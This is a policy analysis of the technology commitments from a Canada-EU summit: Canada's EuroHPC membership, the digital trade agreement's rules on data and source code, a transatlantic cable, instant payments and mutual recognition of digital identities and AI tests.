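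The political argument for joining is that middle powers do better together. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told reporters in December 2025 that neither Canada nor Europe had the scale to compete alone, and that together they would have more talent and scale. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute was less enthusiastic, telling Osman and Hemmadi that Canada, unlike the EU, had been reluctant to confront the big technology companies for fear of American retaliation. Bednar did not object to a coalition of willing countries, but asked "what else is Canada going to do?" Joining EuroHPC is an easy step for a government that fears retaliation, because it imposes nothing on any American company.

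### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, made the sharpest criticism on the day the news broke. In the Politico report that Slashdot reprinted, Leicht called shared computing "one of the most obvious short-term 'middle power' cooperation plays in AI" but said that for now it "doesn't put a dent into the actual dependence" on the United States. Leicht argued that as long as the US builds gigawatt-scale clusters, only cooperation that leads to "massive buildouts" will help.

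Leicht had made a similar point about Europe in May, telling a Carnegie conference that "the first big problem is scale", according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Mark Scott similarly wrote after the summit that the countries involved would have to invest potentially tens of billions of dollars.

The numbers support Leicht's argument. Canada's entry adds another country competing for the European network's chips without adding any chips, and the whole network is a small fraction of the size of one American site. The planned gigafactories are the kind of build-out Leicht has in mind, but seven of them at the minimum size would hold roughly 490,000 to 665,000 chips. If those chips were like JUPITER's, the seven sites together would have about half the computing power Colossus 2 has today. Newer chips would close much of that gap, though the American sites will also have grown by the time the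 gigafactories are built. The EU will also be only "a minority tenant" in the gigafactories, according to *The AI Gigafactory* in Internet Policy Review.

### Whether research is a separate need

Defenders of the agreement can reply that Leicht is judging it by the wrong goal. Most scientists want to run a climate simulation, model how proteins fold or train a modest model on their own data, not train a rival to the leading commercial models, and a few hundred chips matter a great deal to them. This fits how EuroHPC divides the work. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* describes the AI factories as mainly supporting research and the gigafactories as being for developing and training complex models.

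The reply is convincing for research. The illustrative 3% share of JUPITER comes to 2.8 million chip-hours a year. That is enough to train about 95 models of the size used in the earlier calculation (7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens), or to run about 14 climate projects of 50,000 node-hours each. Canadian researchers would notice the difference, particularly in fields where a few groups do most of the large simulations.

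Canada's share is almost irrelevant to frontier training, the training of the most capable models. A run that uses a million H100 equivalents for 100 days takes 2.4 billion chip-hours. The largest award EuroHPC makes to a company is 2.4 million GPU-hours, a thousandth of that. JUPITER would need more than eleven years to complete the run, even if no one else used the machine. Epoch AI has estimated that, on current trends, the largest runs could soon use even more chips, 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

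But the two needs overlap in places. Some researchers want to study how very large models behave, and they need either the models themselves or enough computing to train something comparable. A start-up may develop its product on an AI factory's machine and then need far more capacity, available at all hours, to serve customers, which free development time does not provide. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told Josh Scott that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

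The reply also does not address Leicht's question. It gives a good reason to join EuroHPC, but Leicht never denied that there was one. Both governments presented the summit as a way to reduce vulnerability, and making this reply means conceding Leicht's point about that.

### Which kinds of dependence change

Ottawa's new Access Fund rules include a fairly precise test for sovereign computing. A provider qualifies if it is Canadian-owned and operated, makes its decisions in Canada, and stores and processes data there, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*. A spokesperson told McIntyre that the definition applies strictly to the fund, but JUPITER, a German machine, would fail every part of it. Time on JUPITER gives Canada a useful second foreign supplier, but Canada would not control the machine.

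How much a second supplier helps depends on what Canada is trying to protect itself against.

EuroHPC membership does almost nothing to reduce Canada's dependence on American AI chips. EuroHPC's six largest machines all use AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, and so will Alice Recoque. If the United States restricted supplies to its allies, operators in Jülich would have the same trouble getting replacements as operators in Kingston. EuroHPC funds the design of European processors, but these are years away from replacing American AI chips. Canada's own supercomputer will have the same weakness. The rules allow foreign-made parts, and ISED asks applicants only to assess and reduce the risk, according to its *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*. *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada* (Lowey, 2026) reports that Mullin and Jaxson Khan of the University of Toronto think Canada cannot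 achieve full AI sovereignty because of the global supply chain. They recommend protecting the most sensitive data and avoiding too much reliance on foreign suppliers.

Membership does most to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States in **cloud services**, though the effect is limited. A lab that trains its model at Jülich does not have to rent an American company's servers. But a supercomputer with a queue cannot run a hospital's booking system or a bank's chatbot, so everyday cloud use stays with its current providers. Canada's domestic policy has far more effect. At C$4 an hour, the C$118 million that the Access Fund has committed would buy more than ten times Canada's illustrative yearly share of JUPITER. Until November, however, the fund paid the same 67% rate for computing from Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies, provided the equipment and data stayed in Canada. Policy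 Options, a Canadian policy magazine, published criticism that Canada risks "funding its own dependence" by relying on foreign-controlled data centres.

EuroHPC provides computing, not finished AI models, so a Canadian office that uses an American chatbot will go on using it. A Canadian developer could use a large award of computing time to train an alternative. At the speed assumed earlier, 2.4 million GPU-hours would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens. This would be a capable model for a specialised purpose or a less common language, but it would not match the best American ones, and the developer would still have to pay for the computing to run it.

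**US law and export controls.** Membership reduces Canada's exposure to US law but has the opposite effect on its exposure to export controls. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. A data centre in Québec gives no protection if an American company runs it, so Ottawa has good reason to consider ownership as well as location. The Jülich centre is a German public institution, so moving research data there from an American cloud removes most of that exposure and puts the data under German and EU law.

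American export controls can continue to apply to American chips and software after they leave the United States. Canada has traditionally been exempt from most US licensing requirements, but Washington can withdraw that exemption. Using European machines offers little protection, because they depend on the same American suppliers for parts and updates.

Even the connection to Europe may run through the United States. McLauchlan cites an estimate from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that about 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Encryption keeps the contents private in transit but does not help if the route is cut. The direct transatlantic cable that the leaders discussed in Montréal is still a proposal.

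## What the digital trade agreement changes for businesses

Businesses cannot rely on the Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement yet. Canada and the EU finished negotiating it on 30 October 2026 but have not signed it, brought it into force or published the text. In *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, the law professor Geist (2026) expects publication to take months and thinks the text will probably follow the EU's agreement with Singapore. That agreement, the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade*, is public and the best guide to the details, though Canada may have negotiated changes.

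### The steps left

The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) sets out the EU's next steps. Lawyers check the wording, translators put it into all the EU's languages, and the proposal then goes to the Council and the European Parliament. The Council authorises the signature, and Parliament must give its consent before the Council can conclude the agreement.

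The Canadian government normally presents a signed treaty to the House of Commons and waits 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the treaty requires changes to Canadian law, Parliament must also pass a bill, as it did for CETA, the existing Canada-EU trade agreement.

Neither side has announced a date. The EU and Singapore finished negotiating their digital trade agreement in July 2024, signed it in May 2025 and, as RegFollower reported, brought it into effect on 1 February 2026. At the same pace, Canada and the EU would sign in the summer of 2027, and the rules would apply from about May 2028.

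National parliaments in the EU probably won't delay the digital trade agreement the way they have delayed CETA, which has applied only provisionally since 2017. *EU-Canada digital trade agreement could be finalized in autumn, official says* (Kroet, 2026) reported in June that ten EU countries had yet to ratify CETA. They have a say because CETA is an agreement with the EU "and its Member States", according to the Canadian implementing act on Justice Canada's website. The Singapore agreement is with the EU alone, and the Commission's next steps for the agreement with Canada do not include national ratification.

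### Data flows and local storage

A government can force companies to keep data inside its borders, which means that a foreign supplier has to rent servers there or give up the market. The Singapore agreement bans five versions of this. Neither side may:

- require companies to use computing equipment on its territory, or equipment that it has certified
- require them to store or process data on its territory
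- forbid them to store or process data in the other side's territory
- allow transfers abroad only if the company also meets one of these local requirements
- forbid them to bring data into its own territory.

A Canadian firm can usually store a French factory's maintenance records in Toronto, but at present it has to check the rules of each EU country and sector where it has customers. It would still have to check under the agreement. The main benefit would be protection against future laws, since the agreement would make it harder for France to forbid such storage later.

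The Singapore rule protects companies that are set up under one side's law and do substantial business there. A Toronto start-up incorporated in Delaware might not qualify as Canadian, just as it might not for EuroHPC. The Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud company could qualify, because the test does not depend on ownership. If Canada has accepted the same definition, the agreement will let data flow more freely without favouring Canadian-owned suppliers.

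### Personal data and the adequacy decision

The agreement should change very little for personal data, such as names, email addresses and customer histories. In its proposed *Directives for the Negotiation of a Digital Trade Agreement with Canada* (2025), the European Commission sought rules against unjustified requirements to store data locally, without negotiating or affecting the EU's data protection rules.

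Those rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows personal data to leave the EU without further safeguards if the Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. The Commission adopted such an "adequacy decision" for Canada in December 2001 and confirmed it in January 2024. The decision covers Canadian organisations subject to PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for commercial activities. It does not cover government departments, for example, so an EU company that sends them personal data generally needs another legal basis, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses.

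The trade agreement would not protect the adequacy decision. The Commission can withdraw that decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it, as the court did with two successive arrangements for the United States. The Singapore agreement lets each side keep whatever rules on personal data transfers it "deems appropriate", provided its law offers a generally available way to make transfers. The GDPR already meets that condition. If Canada lost its adequacy decision, Canadian firms would have to rely on contract clauses, and the trade agreement would probably not help them.

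### Contracts, invoices, consumers and spam

Most of the remaining rules resemble existing Canadian and EU laws. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the Canadian text follows the Singapore one.

| Subject | What a firm does now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Pays none, because CETA already bans them | Almost nothing; sales taxes would still apply |
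| Permission to operate | Checks whether its service needs a licence | No government could require a licence just because the service is online |
| Contracts | Makes most contracts online, except where the law requires another form | No government could reject a contract just because it is electronic, though legal exceptions would remain |
| Signatures | Uses an EU "qualified" signature where the law requires the equivalent of handwriting | Courts could not reject a signature just because it is electronic, but a Canadian one would not automatically count as qualified |
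| Invoices | Follows each country's format and tax rules | Governments would have to design their systems to work across the border |
| Consumer protection | Follows the rules on information, refunds and safety in the customer's country | Both sides would have to keep laws against deception and give consumers a way to seek redress |
| Marketing messages | Gets consent, identifies itself and lets people unsubscribe | Both governments would have to maintain these requirements |

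Scott suggested that the agreement could spare firms conflicting requirements on contracts and invoices, though the rules on contracts already conflict little. According to the law firm BLG, the federal government and most provinces, though not Québec, have based their e-commerce laws on a United Nations model law, and EU law already recognises electronic signatures.

Invoicing could change more. The Singapore agreement defines an electronic invoice as a structured file that the buyer's software can process automatically, which excludes a PDF attached to an email. Each EU country can still choose its own system, but that system must be able to exchange invoices with the other side's systems and, where appropriate, follow international standards. A Canadian firm with customers in several countries might eventually need one invoicing program instead of several.

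The customs rule adds some long-term security. World Trade Organization members have had moratoriums on duties on electronic transmissions, but each lasted only two years, as the Canadian Bar Association's *Potential WTO Negotiations on E commerce* explained. CETA's ban on these duties has no such limit, so Canadian and EU firms already have the main benefit.

Exporters of goods may gain more from a Canadian bill than from the agreement. Shippers still use paper bills of lading because the holder of the document has the right to claim the cargo, and anyone can copy an ordinary computer file. *Buried in Bill C-39* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Enabling Digital Trade Act would accept an electronic document if a reliable method shows that one person has exclusive control of it. The act would apply only where federal law requires or permits a paper trade document, and firms could still use paper.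 *Canada Moves To Strengthen Economic Independence From US* (Percival, 2026) reported in December that the House of Commons had passed Bill C-39, which contains the act, by 169 votes to 153. The bill still needs the Senate's approval. Under the Singapore agreement, each side need only "endeavour" to have such a law.

### A sale from Waterloo to Lyon

Suppose a company in Waterloo, Ontario, sells a delivery firm in Lyon a one-year subscription to its route-planning software for €12,000. The software stores the names, phone numbers and working hours of 40 drivers.

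Both managers sign the contract electronically. French courts can already accept a contract signed this way, so the digital trade agreement would only confirm that. The parties still have to choose which country's law applies and which courts would hear a dispute.

The Waterloo company bills €12,000 without French value added tax. The customer declares the 20% tax, €2,400, to the French authorities and can normally deduct it. France is phasing in compulsory electronic invoicing between businesses established there, but a supplier with no establishment in France can normally still send a PDF. If the company later opens an office in Lyon, compatible invoicing systems would save it some work. The agreement doesn't change the customs duty on the software, which is already zero.

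The trade agreement does not change the GDPR's rules for the drivers' data. The GDPR still requires a contract that specifies what the Waterloo company may do with the data, how it keeps the data secure and which subcontractors it may use. The adequacy decision allows storage in Toronto. If the company uses a server in Virginia instead, the onward transfer to the United States needs its own legal basis.

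The software also stores fuel use, distances and engine temperatures. The GDPR does not apply to these figures when they do not relate to an identifiable driver. If France later ordered transport firms to keep such records on French servers, Canada could object under the agreement. The company would normally have to ask the Canadian government to take up the case, because trade agreements of this kind bind governments.

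If the customer were a private individual, the company would have to charge French tax, follow EU consumer law and probably appoint a representative in the EU for data protection. The agreement would not replace these duties either. Little would therefore change for the Waterloo company when the agreement takes effect.

### How the exceptions limit the rules

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists seven areas where Canada keeps its ability to regulate: privacy, public-sector data, government procurement, culture, cybersecurity, financial regulation and national security. How much freedom Canada has in each will depend on the agreement's wording, which may exclude some areas altogether and may require Canada to justify its measures in others.

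The Singapore agreement gives culture and public-sector data the strongest protection by excluding audiovisual and broadcasting services and information held by or for a government. If Canada's agreement had the same terms, a province could require a contractor to keep provincial health records in Canada without showing that the requirement was necessary, because the ban on local storage requirements would not apply. Likewise, a Canadian cloud company could not use the agreement to challenge a French rule requiring ministries to store sensitive data in the EU.

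A separate, broad privacy clause in the agreement leaves the GDPR intact. It would also protect Canadian privacy law, including Québec's rules on sending personal information outside the province.

The ban on local storage requirements still applies when a government cites cybersecurity, so the government has to justify breaking it. Suppose Canada ordered private farms to store all data from their machinery in Canada for cybersecurity reasons. Cybersecurity is a legitimate objective under the Singapore agreement, but the order also could not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and it could not restrict transfers more than necessary. If encryption and regular security checks would protect the data equally well, Canada would have trouble defending the order. A narrower order for the machines that control a region's water supply would have a better chance.

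The long list of legitimate objectives includes social cohesion, online safety, trustworthy AI, the fight against disinformation and "other comparable objectives". A determined government could probably fit most digital policies under one of these headings, so in practice the test of necessity would be the main limit on them.

The Singapore agreement has separate provisions for procurement, financial regulation and national security, including one for measures that keep the financial system stable. In the Canada-EU talks, finance was still under negotiation in August. Kroet (2026), in *EU, Canada aiming to conclude digital trade agreement by Oct 29-30 summit*, reported that Canada had asked for specific rules on financial data. Finance is on Canada's list, which suggests that Ottawa got at least some of what it wanted, but banks should wait for the text before changing where they keep records.

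The exceptions also affect Canada's efforts to build sovereign computing. Ottawa could still require its own data to be stored in Canada. The AI Compute Access Fund is probably allowed too, because it rewards local storage without requiring it, by paying a larger share of the bill when a company uses a Canadian-owned provider. A law that forced every private company to use Canadian data centres would be much harder to justify.

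### Source code and the inspection of AI systems

Software companies fear that a foreign government will demand their source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, before letting them into its market, and then pass it to local competitors. The Singapore agreement bans such demands as a condition for importing, selling or using software. Canadian and European firms rarely face them in each other's markets now, so the same ban would again mainly protect against future demands.

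But a ban without exceptions could obstruct regulators. For example, a French company might sell Canadian employers an AI system that ranks job applicants. If a Canadian regulator suspected that the system penalizes women, the company might refuse to hand over the code and argue that the regulator was making access a condition for selling the system.

The Singapore text allows regulators, police, courts and official product-testing bodies to require access to source code, before or after a product goes on sale, to enforce laws with a legitimate public purpose. These purposes include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Authorities that get access must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Regulators can also order changes to the code, and competition authorities can order a company to share it where needed to remedy a violation. Canada could therefore investigate the hiring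 system, and could probably require an inspection before a company sells a high-risk system.

Canada has accepted tighter limits on demands for source code in CUSMA, its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. CUSMA protects algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself. It lets regulators and courts obtain them for a "specific" investigation, inspection or proceeding, which is a weaker basis for routine checks of every product. CUSMA would still govern demands for American companies' code, so a Canadian regulator might have more freedom to inspect a French AI system than an American one.

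Source code is also only part of what an AI inspector needs. A modern AI system's behaviour depends mostly on its weights (the numbers it learns during training) and its training data. The Singapore agreement does not define source code or mention weights, so it is unclear whether its ban on demands for source code covers them. To test the hiring system, a regulator might learn more by submitting thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which the ban would not prevent.

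The Canadian text is most likely to differ from the Singapore one on source code. When talks began in March, the Commission's aims included a ban on forced transfers of source code, according to a release reprinted by the business association EACCNY. MLex's *EU, Canada make progress on cross-border data flows, privacy* (2026) reported substantial progress on data flows and privacy in the June round, but Kroet listed source code among the unresolved issues in mid-August. The Commission's October summary does not mention source code, perhaps for brevity. The points to check in the final text are whether regulators can act before a sale, whether product-testing bodies have the same powers, and whether the ban extends to algorithms.

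Some business advocates want regulators to have less access to source code. *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), a submission by the think tank ITIF, urged Canada to avoid "backdoors" in source-code disclosure. The worry is reasonable because an inspector's copy can leak, but strict confidentiality rules would address much of that risk. If the agreement required regulators to prove harm before seeing the code, they might be unable to prove it.

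### The dispute over whose rules Canada follows

More broadly, Geist warns that Canada may be exchanging American pressure on its digital policy for European pressure. Geist's *Elbows Up With Europe Too* (2026) points out that the EU has exported its regulatory standards for decades. Canada consulted the public in 2022 on its own model digital trade agreement but never published one, so the European version may become the Canadian standard by default.

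*Code Before Clause*, an essay by a trade lawyer, called on Canada to suspend the early discussions until it had built its own capacity to govern digital technology. If talks went ahead, the essay argued, Canada should write its own standards into the agreement, including its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs how federal departments use automated systems. If the agreement follows the Singapore model, the directive should be safe without special wording, because that model excludes government data and allows departments to negotiate access to source code when they buy software.

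Other experts want Canada to move closer to the EU. Leblond and Camilleri (2025) argued that the agreement would succeed only if Canada aligned itself more with European rules, and that it could lead to a single data area among like-minded countries. Leblond has described a "data trilemma", in which a country cannot have free data flows, strong public trust in how companies handle data, and wholly independent national rules all at once. The term also appears in The Wire Report's *Canada-EU digital trade deal could set global standard for data, privacy regulations* (2026). Leblond would give up some of the independence, while ITIF would rather keep PIPEDA's existing approach to data transfers and a flexible approach to AI.

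The Canadian government answers by pointing to its list of seven protected areas and the public consultation it held in the summer of 2025. The list is a good answer to fears that the agreement will import EU law wholesale, as nothing in the Singapore text requires a country to copy the GDPR or the EU's AI Act. But it is not a full answer to Geist, because Canada already has to keep its privacy law close enough to the EU's to retain the adequacy decision, and no exception in a trade agreement can remove that pressure.

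### What it adds to CETA and how much trade is at stake

CETA already governs whether a Canadian firm may sell a service in the EU. The digital agreement mainly covers how the firm sells and delivers that service electronically. The EU's digital agreement with Singapore and the older EU-Singapore trade agreement are split in the same way, so a firm that is excluded from a market under CETA is unlikely to gain access through the new agreement.

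| Subject | CETA | EU-Singapore digital agreement | Canada-EU digital agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | A rule for financial firms | A general rule with broad exceptions | A framework against unjustified restrictions |
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Ban | Ban | An aim in March 2026, absent from the October summary |
| Source code | No specific rule | Protection, with access for regulators | An aim in March 2026, absent from the October summary |
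| Electronic signatures | Dialogue | Binding rules | Rules to promote their use |
| Spam | Dialogue | Binding rules | Binding rules |

The Commission values Canada-EU trade in digitally delivered services at €19.8 billion in 2025, about 15% of their total trade of more than €130 billion. The EU sold €11.2 billion of these services to Canada and bought €8.6 billion, so European suppliers have somewhat more trade to protect than Canadian ones. Canada's sales of these services to the EU are worth well under 1% of its annual economic output.

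Firms did all €19.8 billion of this trade without the agreement. The total covers software and any other service that a supplier delivers over a network, such as remote consulting or insurance. The Commission predicts further growth but gives no figure. As an illustration, if the agreement raised this trade by 5%, the increase would be about €1 billion a year, or less than 1% of all trade between Canada and the EU.

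## The other technology commitments and how far each has got

EuroHPC membership and the Digital Trade Agreement are the most advanced technology items from the Montréal summit. The rest range from a finished competition agreement to ideas without a budget. The official texts use "will" for nearly all of them, which makes it harder to tell what the two sides have agreed.

### How to sort the promises

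A commitment is in effect if people can already rely on it. It is negotiated but not in force if officials have settled a text that the governments still have to sign and approve. It is under negotiation if the two sides have opened talks on a specific agreement or promised to do so. Anything less is a stated intention, meaning a goal with no text and often no date or budget.

The verbs in the release of 30 October usually show how far each commitment has got. The Prime Minister of Canada wrote that Canada "has joined" EuroHPC, that the two sides "concluded negotiations toward" a competition agreement, and that they "will negotiate" on payments. But the release describes the Digital Trade Agreement as concluded, although only the negotiations had ended. Its list of subjects for negotiation also includes a working group that will only "explore" opening markets to each other's banks, insurers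 and financial technology firms.

| Item | Stage | Next step | Who must take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC membership | In effect | Apply for and award computing time | Canadian applicants, EuroHPC |
| Digital Trade Agreement | Negotiated, not in force | Check the text, sign, approve | Commission, Council, European Parliament, Ottawa |
| Competition agreement | Negotiated, not in force | Sign, approve | The same institutions |
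| Linked instant payments | Under negotiation | Open talks; get Canada's own system running | Both sides; Payments Canada |
| The next Horizon Europe | Under negotiation | Open talks | Commission, Ottawa |
| Destination Earth | Stated intention | Agree on Canada's contribution | Commission, Ottawa |
| Transatlantic data cable | Stated intention | Choose a route, an owner and a source of money | Both sides, private investors |
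| Digital identities | Stated intention | Run pilots, then agree on recognition | Commission, Ottawa, provinces |
| AI safety assessments | Stated intention | Agree on which tests to recognise | Commission, Ottawa |
| Cybersecurity arrangements | Stated intention | Compare requirements | Commission, Ottawa |
| AI infrastructure and sovereign cloud | Stated intention | Name a project and a budget | Both sides |
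| European satellite navigation and communications | Stated intention | Agree on terms of access | Commission, Ottawa |
| Market access for financial technology firms | Stated intention | Set up the working group | Both sides |
| Early warning of online interference | Stated intention | Write the cooperation framework | Both sides |
| Canada's stake in Cohere | Stated intention | Complete the investment | Ottawa, Cohere |
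| Associate membership | Stated intention | Define it | Leaders, at the 2027 summit |

The first three rows of the table are the three technology items that Scott, in Tech Policy Press on 2 November, counted as more than proposals. The count is right, but Canadians can use EuroHPC membership, while the other two items are agreements that do not yet bind anyone. Digital identity belongs among the intentions because the memorandum the two sides signed in December 2025 gives nobody a right to have a credential accepted, although signing it arguably took the work further than a proposal.

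On 3 November, the EU announced funding for an Arctic cable, and Canada's AI minister discussed common AI standards in Berlin. Both items are in the lower part of the table, and neither moved to a higher stage as a result.

### Destination Earth

Destination Earth, the EU's digital twin of the planet, is a detailed computer model that combines simulations with observations and lets users test different conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the simulations, the European Space Agency provides the platform for using them, and EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency, manages the data. The first two twins cover extreme weather and adaptation to climate change.

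The project stands out for its fine detail. Many global climate models divide the Earth's surface into squares about 100 kilometres wide, while the climate twin uses squares roughly 5 kilometres wide. The Earth's surface measures about 510 million square kilometres, so the number of squares rises from about 51,000 to more than 20 million, or 400 times as many. Smaller squares also need shorter time steps, about 20 times as many for each simulated year. The same simulation therefore takes roughly 400 × 20 = 8,000 times as much calculation, which is why the project needs EuroHPC's supercomputers.

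The model can show valleys, coastlines and large storms that a coarser one averages out. City planners could use it to simulate how a past flood would have unfolded in a climate two degrees warmer, and decide from the result how high to build a barrier.

Henna Virkkunen called Destination Earth "one of Europe's most strategic data assets" at the announcement. McLauchlan gave no sum or task for Canada's contribution. Canada has much to offer, including a weather service with its own global forecasting model and long records from the Arctic, where Europe has fewer observations. Funding could be harder, because the EU pays for Destination Earth mainly through the Digital Europe Programme. Canada does not appear to be associated with that programme, so Canadian organisations may need a special arrangement before they can win contracts. Canadian researchers will also need to know whether they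 can run their own simulations or only download finished results.

### A data cable that avoids the United States

Canada and the EU said they would take the first steps towards a new transatlantic cable, which they called "a direct, secure route for rapid data exchange". EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership* reports that they had already agreed in December 2025 to explore new routes, including in the Arctic. The summit promise is a little firmer, but McLauchlan reports no route, builder or budget.

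The case for the cable rests on the estimate that about 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. A cable to Europe could divert only the part of that traffic that travels between Canada and Europe or places beyond Europe. The rest includes traffic to American websites and data centres, and traffic between two places in Canada that crosses the border because the Canadian networks exchange it in an American city.

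If 10% of Canada's traffic is with Europe and all of it now crosses the United States, moving it all to the new cable would cut the American share from 80% to 70%. Exchanging more domestic traffic inside Canada could reduce the share further and would not require an ocean cable.

Network operators also choose routes by price and contract. Halifax already has direct cables to Ireland and Britain, yet much Canadian traffic goes through New York because so many networks connect there. A new cable would be most valuable as a backup, for instance if an accident or a political dispute interrupted the American routes. It would also help organisations willing to pay for a guaranteed path, such as a hospital network sending research data to Jülich.

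One private proposal fits the governments' description. Tom's Hardware's *Norwegian undersea cable builder pitches 2,800-mile transatlantic data link* puts its cost at $620 million. InternetUA's *Канада та Європа прокладуть інтернет-кабель в обхід США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, identifies the company as Bulk Infrastructure and the project as Leif Erikson. The cable would run about 4,500 kilometres from southern Norway to Happy Valley-Goose Bay in Labrador, then continue overland through Québec to Montréal. The company wants a Canadian partner to take a controlling stake. It needs approval from Canada and the EU, and the support of Indigenous communities along the land route. People in the industry had discussed the project for several years, but by late October nobody had made a final decision to build it.

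If the governments adopt this project or a similar one, their funding will matter more than their signature. Martha Hall Findlay of the University of Calgary told Smith before the summit that governments can make rules and treaties, but "businesses actually have to do the work". If Ottawa committed to buying capacity for its own departments, that would be a good sign that the cable is moving towards construction, because a builder could borrow against the commitment.

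Udinmwen (2026) reports in *EU backs new Arctic subsea cable linking Greenland directly to Europe* that the EU has since committed $119 million to a different cable, which avoids US territory. That is about a fifth of the estimated cost of Leif Erikson. An older cable connects Greenland with Newfoundland, so Canada might gain another, indirect route to Europe, but the EU's money does not pay for the direct cable promised in Montréal.

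### Linked instant payments

An instant payment reaches the recipient's account within seconds, at any hour, and the sender's bank cannot normally reverse it. Banks in the euro area must offer these payments in euros and may not charge more for them than for ordinary transfers. Canadians can send each other money quickly through Interac, a private network, but Canada's national instant payment system, the Real-Time Rail, is years late.

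Canada told EU officials in 2025 that it would launch a fast payments system in 2026 and give non-bank payment companies wider access to the core infrastructure (Global Affairs Canada, 2025). At the end of October 2026, McLauchlan wrote in BetaKit that a first phase was expected in the autumn. BetaKit had earlier reported that this phase would probably not include the big banks. Most Canadians keep their money at those banks, so few people could use a link to Europe until the banks join.

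Connecting the two systems requires several institutions to coordinate each payment. If a mother in Halifax sends C$800 to her son in Lyon, her bank has to check the recipient and show her an exchange rate. The Real-Time Rail then moves the dollars to an institution that holds both currencies. That institution pays out the euros through a European instant system, and the son's bank credits his account. The operators must make sure that both halves of the payment succeed or both fail, and the banks have only seconds to check for fraud and sanctions.

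The two sides therefore have to agree on who converts the money, who bears any losses, and what data the banks may share. Canada's Prime Minister promised negotiations on this "over the coming months" but gave no launch date. A European link is unlikely to reach ordinary customers before the domestic system works well.

### Recognising each other's identities and tests

The leaders' plans for digital identity, AI safety and cybersecurity all depend on mutual recognition, which means each side accepts the other's documents or tests without repeating the work.

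Digital identity has the longest record. The December 2025 memorandum covers "Digital Credentials, Digital Identity Wallets and Trust Services", and Biometric Update's *EU and Canada agree to collaborate on digital ID mutual recognition, pilots* reported plans for trials. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the steps in order: sharing knowledge, testing technologies, aligning standards and, in future, recognising each other's credentials. According to Scott, the summit commitment was still to "work toward" recognition.

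A wallet is a phone app that holds official documents in digital form. When a university issues a digital degree, it adds a cryptographic signature that others can check but cannot forge. If the graduate applies for a job in Amsterdam, the employer's software checks the signature and looks up the university on a list of trusted issuers. Making the software compatible is fairly easy, but it is harder for Canada and the EU each to trust the checks that the other makes before issuing a document.

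Ottawa cannot make all the important Canadian credentials work in Europe by itself, because provinces issue driving licences, birth certificates and health cards. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which gives Canadian officials a common European design to test against. The next substantial step would be a pilot in which, for example, a European bank opens an account for a customer using a Canadian credential.

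For AI, "safety assessments" could mean testing very capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, or proving that a product meets legal requirements. Government institutes on both sides could share methods and results from the first kind of assessment without a treaty. The second kind is required by the EU's AI Act, under which a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has to show that the system meets rules on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Companies often do this assessment themselves, but in some cases they need an independent body. The Act allows that body to be outside the EU if its country has an agreement with the EU. CETA already contains such an arrangement for products including toys and electrical equipment, so the two sides have a model they could extend to AI.

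A Canadian company would gain most from recognised product tests, because a laboratory in Canada could then assess its software once for both markets. But the laboratory would still apply EU rules to products going to Europe. Scott warned that shared regulatory and technical standards "may prove challenging to implement through domestic legislation", and product testing is likely to raise that difficulty.

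McLauchlan also reported that officials were considering an AI regulatory body. The table omits it because it was only under consideration. It could still matter for recognition, since the EU will want to know which Canadian authority supervises the testers and can withdraw their approval.

Connected products raise the same issue under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of devices and software to design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities. A Canadian maker of industrial sensors could save time if European authorities accepted a Canadian laboratory's report. But manufacturers can assess most simple products themselves, so recognition of Canadian reports would mainly help with riskier products.

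Canada has moved faster on AI safety with Germany alone. Evan Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, met in Berlin, where they stressed common AI standards and discussed building on their countries' recently announced investments in LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that works on safer AI designs (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). This cooperation supports research, but making a Canadian test valid across the EU requires an agreement with the EU itself.

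### The competition agreement

The competition agreement will let Canadian and European authorities work more closely against companies that fix prices or abuse their market power on both sides of the Atlantic. The Brussels Times calls it a "second-generation" agreement, which in EU practice usually means that the authorities can exchange confidential evidence from their investigations, under safeguards, even without the consent of the company concerned. If two software suppliers agreed on prices for Canadian and European customers, for example, investigators in Ottawa could use emails that the Commission had found. Each side will keep its own authorities and laws. Like the Digital Trade Agreement, the competition agreement still has to be signed and approved.

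### Canada's stake in Cohere

On the first day of the summit, Canada announced a stake in Cohere, which develops AI language models mainly for companies and governments. BetaKit put the investment at up to C$1.6 billion, nearly twice the C$890 million that Ottawa has set aside for its public AI supercomputer. Because that figure is a maximum, the table counts the whole investment as an intention until the government completes it. This is cautious, since Ottawa needs no treaty to buy shares.

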